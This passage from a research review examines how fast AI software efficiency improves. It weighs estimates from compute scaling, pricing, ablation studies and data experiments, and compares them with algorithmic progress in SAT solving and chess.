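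Quite different comparisons suggest that AI software improves at least a few-fold a year, and their agreement is the best reason to believe it. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, which used about the same training compute but does much better on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Using the relationship between compute and scores among GPT models, he estimates that this implies a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year. The evidence that the rate is 10-fold rather than 3-fold is much weaker.

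### Laboratories with better software than their rivals

The equation in the 2024 study has one software trend for everyone, so every laboratory has equally good methods on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this false assumption can distort the estimated rate. He keeps only the part of the equation about training text and takes logarithms:

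ln(loss) = constant − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε.

The new term ε is how much better a laboratory's software is than the average for its year. Analysts can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. This biases their estimates if ε is related to D, the amount of text. The two may be related because laboratories choose D themselves, often after learning from small experiments how good their methods are.

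Suppose two laboratories reach the same loss in the same year, one with excellent methods and 1 unit of text, the other with poor methods and 10 units (invented figures). The analyst assumes that their software is equally good, so the extra text seems to make no difference, and the estimate of β is too low. Because datasets also grew over the years, the analyst then attributes too much of the improvement over time to the date, and the estimate of β_year is too high. Both errors raise the estimate of β_year/β, the rate of software progress.

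If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text, the errors reverse and the estimate is too low. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Firms good at handling data may also be good at algorithms, but a firm whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a huge dataset.

He estimates how large the distortion could be by comparing two values of β, about 0.37 from experiments that held the algorithms fixed and about 0.04 from Ho and colleagues. Since β is the denominator of the rate, the rate could be about nine times too high. The correction applies to the exponential growth rate, which is ln 3, or 1.10, for growth of 3 times a year. A ninth of that is 0.12, and e^0.12 is about 1.13, so the corrected progress would be about 13 per cent a year.

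That correction is probably far too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the two values could differ for many other reasons, one of which Ho and colleagues had already offered. About 80 per cent of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations. Over much of that range, the curves with low and high exponents have similar slopes, so their data barely distinguish the two. The fixed-level comparisons don't use β, and they still gave 1.7 to 4.1 times a year for language models. Those comparisons have their own problems, but it would be odd for them to show a fourfold gain if progress were really 13 per cent.

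Whitfill's simulations better illustrate the effect of a moderate bias. He kept the real dataset sizes and dates, invented the differences between laboratories, and set the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The estimate fell to 16.5 per cent when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and rose to 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These results depend on how much he let laboratories differ, so they are only illustrations, but they show that ordinary business decisions could easily halve or double an estimate.

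Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated k within individual model families, which removes much of this problem from k because the software is the same throughout each family. But their estimate uses three families from a single company to represent the whole industry. Experiments that assign methods and compute at random would be a cleaner solution, but they are expensive at the scale that matters.

### Hidden compute and targeted benchmarks

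Developers rarely publish how much compute they use in post-training, which now includes the training behind reasoning models. This can make estimates of software progress too low or too high. A study of pre-training alone misses any software gains from post-training. A study that uses benchmark scores includes some of those gains, but if its compute figures leave out post-training, it counts the effect of that missing compute as software progress.

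The little evidence available suggests that the gains are large. Ho's table for Epoch AI includes an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. That was a single improvement, so it is weak evidence of the yearly rate. The only yearly figure in his table for post-training alone is Anthropic's informal estimate of 3 times, which the company did not explain.

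Distillation is another way that compute can go uncounted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, called its teacher, and needed about 3 per cent of the training compute. Counting only the small model's training gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main 2025 estimate, and including them lowered it only from 6 to 5 times a year. That small change is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because companies often don't disclose it and some distilled models were probably in the data all along. Training on synthetic text from larger models raises the same difficulty.

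Developers can also train models for particular benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared 9 benchmarks on which major laboratories had published scores with 10 on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test would not detect tuning that improves performance on benchmarks in general but not in real work.

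In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one objection was that such tuning, accidental exposure to test questions, and reasoning training are all more common in later models, which would inflate the estimate. The reply was that reasoning training is software progress, just as the transformer was. Reasoning training does belong in the estimate, but training compute leaves out the extra computation a reasoning model uses on each answer.

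### Prices as a separate check

Prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. The largest of the three samples, for graduate-level science questions, had 138 prices covering 93 models.

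Among models that offered the best score for their price, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because chips got cheaper and companies cut their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, reasoning that competition keeps their prices close to cost. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a decline by a factor of about 3 a year, which they interpret as algorithmic progress.

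This is progress in running models, which can differ a great deal from progress in training them. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one a quarter of the size and trains it on eight times as much text to reach the same score (invented figures). Training becomes less efficient, because it takes twice as much compute (¼ × 8 = 2) to reach that score. But the price falls, because each token costs about a quarter as much to produce. That cost depends mainly on the number of parameters. Reasoning models can have the opposite effect, since they may reach a score with less training but use many more tokens per answer.

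The price data have the same threshold problem as the first method. On the science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7 for the lowest. For software engineering, there are just 21 prices, and the interval includes no progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the price-based estimate of 3 times a year with the 2024 training estimate and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their halving times are 7½, 8 and 6 months, respectively. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first estimate is about running models, the second is about pre-training and the third is an informal guess. The price data make it less plausible that software has hardly improved, but they don't show whether training efficiency grows by 3 or 10 times a year.

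## Do software gains come from new ideas, more computing power or better data?

Software efficiency can rise because someone has a new idea, a laboratory applies an old idea with more computing power, or the training data improve. Estimates of the rate of software progress combine all three. Separating them would help show how much progress would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### The bitter lesson

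In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but it looks fixed over the few years of a typical project, so a researcher who wants results in that time does best by building in what people already know. The program improves at first and then levels off, and a simpler method that improves with more computation later overtakes it.

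In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most researchers were trying to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that assume very little about images replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

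Sutton chose these four histories himself and gives no measurements, and another selection might include computation-heavy methods that failed. Researchers also had to invent self-play, the statistical models of speech and deep neural networks before any amount of hardware could run them. Sutton allows for this when he writes that massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". His essay is poor evidence that research matters less than hardware, though it is some evidence about which kind of research succeeds in the long run.

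### Removing improvements one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by Hans Gundlach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures the contributions of particular ideas by rebuilding older language models and comparing them with newer ones. Its latest version accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. That total is about half the 6,930-fold gain in an earlier 2026 version.

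The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher replaces one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. Gundlach's team took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components one at a time, and measured how much extra compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87-fold |
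| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside the network | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | The original schedule | Under 1.05-fold |

Savings like these don't simply multiply together. The separate results predicted that putting back four older components together would raise the computing power needed by a factor of 3.55, but the measured increase was only 1.33. For the whole change from an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach's team suggest that swapping single components exaggerates what each one contributed, because an older component may work worse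 in a newer model, just as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

The team then added published estimates for improvements they couldn't test well on such small models. These were 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only a few parts of the network for each token), about 3-fold for better datasets and about 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The total came to about 76-fold, or about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated for the field.

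### A gain that grows with compute

Most of that gap disappears if some improvements save more compute in larger models. To look for such improvements, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

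loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a),

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.067 for the LSTM (with A = 39.7) and 0.089 for a Transformer with 2017-style components (with A = 74.9). A Transformer with modern components had an exponent of 0.093, so the components added since 2017 barely changed how the design scales.

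The difference between exponents of 0.067 and 0.089 has a large effect on the compute needed. On the fitted curve, a 2017-style Transformer with 10¹⁸ operations has a removable loss of 74.9 × (10¹⁸)^(−0.089), or 1.87. An LSTM with compute C reaches the same loss when 39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 1.87, which gives about 6.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The LSTM therefore needs about 62 times as much compute as the Transformer. The table repeats the calculation at other scales.

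| Transformer's compute | Removable loss | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280-fold |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,290-fold |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5, although the Transformer itself stays exactly the same.

The second scale-dependent change corrected a rule of thumb for dividing extra compute between more parameters and more training text. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others recommended using most of it for parameters, so that a tenfold increase in compute would mean about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. The 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, by Jordan Hoffmann and others, found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Later work traced the 2020 paper's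 error to its use of small models, its omission of some parameters from the count and its fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

Gundlach's team used Hoffmann's formula for loss to calculate how much extra compute Kaplan's rule requires compared with Chinchilla's, without training any new models. The two rules do equally well at around 10¹⁹ operations. Chinchilla's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², the level the study uses for 2023. The same formula gives a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, which is unknown for many models.

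| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. (The first row is smaller than the 1,290-fold above because a developer following Kaplan's rule would have wasted part of the Transformer's advantage.)

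Neither compute nor two ideas can be given 88 per cent of the credit, because part of the gain comes from combining ideas with compute. Suppose a laboratory starts with an LSTM and 10¹⁶ operations. Switching to the Transformer gives a 14-fold gain, and increasing compute a millionfold gives a millionfold gain. On the fitted curves, doing both gives a gain of 1,290 million times, about 90 times the product of the separate gains. Neither the idea nor the compute produces that factor of 90 by itself, so any division of it between them is a matter of convention.

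*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that growing compute makes scale-dependent ideas like the Transformer harder to miss. If nobody had found the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that someone would soon have noticed. If so, inventing the Transformer in 2017 brought its benefits forward by some years, but they would have come eventually anyway. The argument is weaker for ideas that make small models worse, because researchers may discard those before anyone tries them at scale.

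### Why the baseline changes the measured rate

If a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of software progress depends on which older method an analyst compares with. Suppose laboratories train an unchanged 2017-style Transformer with 4.1 times as much compute every year, the historical growth rate that the study uses. From the fitted exponents, its gain over an LSTM is proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or C^0.33, so the gain rises by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.59, each year. An analyst could correctly report software progress of 59 per cent a year with the LSTM as the baseline, or none with the Transformer as the baseline.

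Gundlach's team make this comparison for modern Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year. They are always twice as efficient as Transformers without that design, so the growth rate is zero when those are the baseline.

In the imagined case, progress relative to the LSTM would stop in the year that compute stopped growing, even though an analyst had measured steady exponential progress until then. A forecaster who extended the 59 per cent rate into a period of fixed compute would be counting gains that only larger training runs could deliver. Such a forecast needs the rate relative to current methods, which nobody has measured well.

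The baseline also affects who benefits. Since 2012, software gains have amounted to a factor of perhaps tens for a university group that trains small models, and thousands for a company at the frontier.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest LSTM in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ operations. Ho argues in an essay for Epoch AI that extending such results by five orders of magnitude is a heroic extrapolation, because the amount of scale dependence might itself change with scale. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, which would need about 10²⁵ operations to match a Transformer trained with 10²², eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM used.

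Small errors in the exponents can therefore greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach's team varied the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain across that range, so the claim that they dominate is more robust than the estimates of 88 per cent and 3,360.

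The exponents could also be wrong because of tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. Better tuning has already changed a similar comparison between optimisers, the methods used to adjust a model's parameters. Researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap. The Transformer results are more reliable, since their exponent falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that an independent study found.

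The total and the 22,000-fold estimate also do not confirm each other, because they differ by a factor of 6.5 and the estimate is itself an extrapolation with a wide margin of error. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss became harder to reach, but any figure beyond the tested range is a reasonable guess.

Some evidence suggests that scale matters even more than the study estimates. The study treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed 2-fold. Forethought cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. One puts it at 7-fold for 10²² operations and the other at 20-fold for only 10²⁰. Reinforcement learning, which the study leaves out, may also depend on scale, because a model too weak to ever solve a problem produces no successes for training to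 reinforce. Forethought thinks this is likely but knows of no clean measurement.

### Sorting past advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier sorted well-known advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances give similar gains at every scale, while compute-dependent ones give large gains at high compute but little or no gain, or even harm, at low compute. The researchers estimated the gains mostly from figures in the papers that introduced each method.

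| Advance | What it does | Gain in training compute | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all tokens at once | 20- to 50-fold | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | 7- to 11-fold | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | 4.8- to 7-fold | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | None | Dependent |
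| Rotary encoding | Represents the order of tokens | 1.7-fold | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals in a stable range | 1.67-fold | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Moves data around the chip more efficiently | None, but 2 to 4 times faster | Independent |

The Transformer shows why an advance might depend on scale. An LSTM reads tokens one after another, so extra chips can't help it much with a single passage. The Transformer compares every token with the others in parallel. This takes more computation per passage, which isn't worthwhile for a small model, but it lets a developer use far more hardware at once.

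*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by one of the team, credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. That overstates their share, because factors that multiply should be compared by their logarithms. Calculated that way, the share from the table is 86 to 89 per cent. This is almost the same as Gundlach's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence, because both estimates rely heavily on the Transformer and the calculation from the table multiplies gains that probably overlap.

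Sanderson and colleagues tested five of the seven advances by adding them to small models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They left out the Transformer and mixture of experts. A gain below 1 means the model made less efficient use of compute with the change than without it.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
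| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The results support the two classes only weakly. Both compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as predicted, but neither produced a gain, so the experiment shows only that their disadvantage shrank. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their value when the model doubled in size. If that continued, they would save almost no compute in a frontier model. The figures for the larger model also have a problem. Sparse and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model in the same number of steps, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition.

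The experiments can't establish how any of these methods behaves at scale, because the two model sizes were so close together and training stopped well before the models had finished learning. They are better evidence that improvements to small models can be found without a large budget. The paper also cites DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's similarly capable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips. That is a large saving, but DeepSeek-V3 relied on mixture of experts, one of the methods classed as compute-dependent.

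### The case for data

None of these experiments varied the training data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data produced most of the software gains of the preceding few years. He says he bases this claim on experience in the field and admits that he has little detailed evidence.

Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. The two have nearly the same design and training set-up, yet Qwen3 is far more capable, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to its data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger collection that included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, computer code and multiple-choice questions. Much of that material resembles the tests used to compare models, so he likens Qwen3 to a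 child whose parents have prepared it for an exam since birth. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on material the tests don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

The comparison isn't clean, because Qwen3's developers also used more text and therefore more compute. But Ho, writing for Epoch AI, makes a similar point by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3. Those models appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency. The visible differences in design seem much too small to explain a gain that large.

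Developers can improve data by filtering out text from which a model learns little, or by using synthetic text and distillation to add examples on chosen subjects. The newest kind of data is the reinforcement learning environment, such as a working copy of a website or file system, where a model practises tasks and receives a score. Millidge describes pixel-perfect replicas of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with recordings of people using them.

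### Old models on new data

Millidge proposed a test that holds compute fixed and trains old and new model designs on old and new data. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a small version of it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published model recipe, meaning the model's design, optimiser and settings. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changing the dataset from the 2019 one to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and changing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

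If those savings multiplied, the two changes together would give a 44-fold saving. But Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. So the 2025 recipe added a factor of about 1.25 for a developer who already had the 2025 data, while the new data added a factor of about 4 for one who already had the recipe. The data contributed more in either order, but the margin depends on which change comes first.

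This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, but it covers a narrow range. The 2019 baseline was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch to Transformers, the largest algorithmic change in Gundlach's account. It also measured the saving on small models, at 10¹⁹ operations, where recipes that depend on scale have little chance to help. Patel and Han themselves think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing the failures that occur as models and clusters grow, and an experiment at this scale can't capture that benefit.

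The benefit of filtering may shrink at the same time. A small model has little capacity, so every poor page displaces something useful, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Very strict filtering also leaves so little text that a developer has to repeat it many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper that Forethought cites, found that with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. How well a dataset performs also depends on the test. The Pile, a large 2020s collection with many scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because the benchmarks mostly covered ordinary English prose.

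*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rougher check using nanochat, a 2026 program that matches GPT-2's score for about $73 of computing time. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. The post suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, faster code for 2.5 and better data for 8. The last three numbers are guesses that happen to give the right total, so they show only that data could plausibly have played a large role.

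On this evidence, better data probably supplied most of the efficiency gain in small Transformers after 2019. It is unknown whether the same is true of frontier models, because both effects of scale make training recipes matter more relative to data filtering, and nobody outside the companies has run the experiment at that size.

### What remains without distilled models

Ho isn't sure that better data explains the gains, because estimates that exclude distilled models don't show the slow progress we would expect if distillation were the main source. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues was slightly higher without those models.

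Undisclosed distillation weakens this test, and the test addresses only one part of Millidge's case. Excluding distilled models does not remove the gains from filtering, paid experts and training environments, so data could still have played a large role in the rapid progress among the remaining models. That progress does count against the narrower idea that small models improved mainly by copying large ones.

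Ho also points out that capabilities rose over the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can, because those algorithms' gains come from larger training runs. Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison because it needed both new algorithms and new practice material. Millidge himself counts it among the few truly important algorithmic advances of recent years.

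### Is making data research?

Making data counts as research effort because it is work put into improving AI, but much of it happens outside the laboratories. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* puts the yearly revenue of the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from AI companies. These suppliers pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and model answers. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

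Some of this work resembles research, and some resembles production. Once someone finds a better method of filtering, a laboratory can apply it to every later dataset at little extra cost. A banker's demonstration mostly teaches a model about banking, so the company has to pay again for law or medicine. Gains from better methods depend on how many good ideas researchers have. Gains from demonstrations can grow with the budget for as long as there are experts to hire, though covering every skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. Millidge compares this approach to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules, and takes the need for so much human effort as a reason to expect AGI somewhat later.

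Leaving out contractors can distort estimates of what research achieves. Economists summarise the returns to research with an exponent r, such that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's own researchers double their cumulative hours while efficiency rises fourfold. Counting only those researchers gives r = 2. If contractors also contributed, and total effort quadrupled, r is 1. An analyst using the first figure would expect far too much from hiring more researchers without also buying more data from contractors.

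Data work also uses computing power, because researchers test a filter by training models on the data it keeps. According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has remarked that many past dataset improvements look like things automated researchers could find by this kind of trial and error. If he is right, extra research labour would speed up data progress more easily than progress that depends on larger training runs, provided the trials stay small.

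## What do rates of progress in other fields show about effort and hardware?

Nobody can easily rerun the past decade of AI with old methods on new chips. People can run such tests in older fields of computing, because a 1990s chess program still runs on a modern computer and many new programs run, slowly, on old machines. Manufacturing offers different evidence, since wars have sometimes changed factory output for reasons that had little to do with cost.

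### Six fields of algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers Boolean satisfiability (SAT), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. A SAT solver is a program that checks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

In some of these fields, testers ran every program on the same or similar machines, so nearly all the improvement came from software. In others, Grace assumed that the programs ran on up-to-date computers and subtracted roughly what faster computers would have contributed from the total improvement. She concluded that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the combined improvement.

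Grace's figures for chess show that the subtraction is very rough. The best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. (Elo is the standard chess rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them.) In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other. Searching one level deeper added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger ones. Each extra level required about six times the speed, so doubling the speed added about 77 points. Later estimates for stronger programs range from almost nothing to 60 points per doubling. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware added about 39 of the 50 points a year by Thompson's figure, and between almost none and 30 by the later ones. Grace's estimate that hardware contributed about half is a reasonable guess,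 but the data would also fit a quarter or three quarters.

| Field | Pace of improvement | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 5–15% a year | Little, as the machines were similar |
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | About half |
| Go | One stone (a step in playing strength) a year | About half |
| Physics simulation | Exponential | About half |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear, as computing power grew 10,000-fold |
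| Mixed integer programming (a kind of planning problem) | Speed doubled each year | None, as the hardware was modern throughout |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

The SAT figure comes from Grace's summary. The yearly cuts in solving time in her tables are larger, ranging from 12 to 29 per cent, and depend on the difficulty of the problem. Among industrial and hand-designed problems, those that initially took under a second became 9 per cent quicker to solve each year, while those that took over 100 seconds became 24 per cent quicker.

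Grace warns that people tend to write about the algorithms that improved fastest. The physics figures, for example, come from a report that argued for more spending on simulation. The estimate of 50 to 100 per cent is therefore best read as describing fields where algorithms improved enough for someone to measure their progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence".

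### How unevenly algorithms improve

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to avoid choosing famous successes. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as putting a list in order. They counted an improvement only if it reduced the worst-case time complexity, which is how fast the maximum number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

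Such an improvement grows with the size of the problem. Simple methods of sorting n items take about n² steps, and better ones take about n × log₂ n. The better methods need about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

Sherry and Thompson compared each family's average yearly improvement with the growth in chip performance on a standard benchmark between 1978 and 2017.

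| Size of problem (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items. Just under half the families barely improved at any problem size, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because someone found a method whose number of steps didn't grow exponentially with problem size, as the old method's had. So Grace's range doesn't hold for algorithms in general. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the American president wrote that algorithms had improved far faster than processors in many areas, but Sherry and Thompson point out that the council based this on linear solvers alone.

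The two studies also seem to disagree about whether progress is smooth. Grace found mostly small improvements, whereas Sherry and Thompson found large, rare ones, with families of algorithms averaging only 1.44 improvements each after the first algorithm. Both can be right because they measure different things. A chess program combines many techniques and its developers adjust it constantly, so its rating usually rises gradually. Sherry and Thompson ignore tuning and record only changes in how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of the problem. Grace's fields also had some jumps. Almost all the progress in chess between 2006 and 2013 came at once, when a new version of the program Rybka appeared.

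Sherry and Thompson include only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, so they exclude neural networks. Designers improved 34 per cent of the known algorithm families during the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade. Some families had reached their theoretical limit by then, and the easy discoveries in others may have run out. Researchers may also have moved to approximate methods, which Sherry and Thompson leave out.

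### Old programs on new machines

Running old software on new machines, and new software on old machines, avoids the guesswork in Grace's subtraction. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), using three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They gave each solver 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem. The table shows the average number solved.

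| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. The two combinations tie at 124 problems if each is credited with every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

The bottom right cell shows more about how the two interact. The new computer alone added 27 problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, so about half of the gain came only from having both. That fraction depends on the choice of problems. Fichte and colleagues picked a set that modern solvers could mostly finish and that was hard for old solvers, and a different set could give a smaller joint effect or none.

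Some of the joint effect probably comes from programmers writing software for the machines they have. MapleSat19, which won a major SAT contest in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one. A 2003 solver running on the new computer solved more than 77. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the same is true of chess and offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. Hippke (2021) ran several tests in response, reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, good processors costing under $1,000 became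 about 8 times as fast. Software therefore contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

Hippke attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the rating gain to hardware. Giving Stockfish 3 8 times the computation raised its rating by 189 points, and the gap between the versions is 379 or 631 points, depending on who measures it. This probably overstates hardware's share, because the gap seems to come from games on equal machines. If so, it contains only the software gain, and the 189 points should be added to the total, which reduces hardware's share to between 23 and 33 per cent.

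Hippke also tested Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s. With about 200 times the computation it had on a 1994 computer, Rebel gained 274 points, which is 23 per cent of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the 1994 computer and Stockfish 13 on a modern one. Hardware's share is larger when progress is measured in computation. Rebel needs about 800 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, so on a logarithmic scale hardware supplied 44 per cent of the gain (a factor of 200 out of 200 × 800). The shares differ because each doubling of computation adds fewer rating points than the one before. Hippke finds that hardware's share of the rating gain falls from about half over 10 years to 22 per cent over 25, for the same reason. A split of "half hardware, half software" in one field or period therefore may not hold in another.

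The chess results and MapleSat19 suggest opposite answers to Christiano's question. Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the computation, so its advantage was about as large on a slow computer as on a fast one. That test had only ten games, but together with the 800-fold advantage over Rebel, it suggests that most of the improvement in chess software would have been useful on the old machines too.

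### Why would algorithms keep pace with chips?

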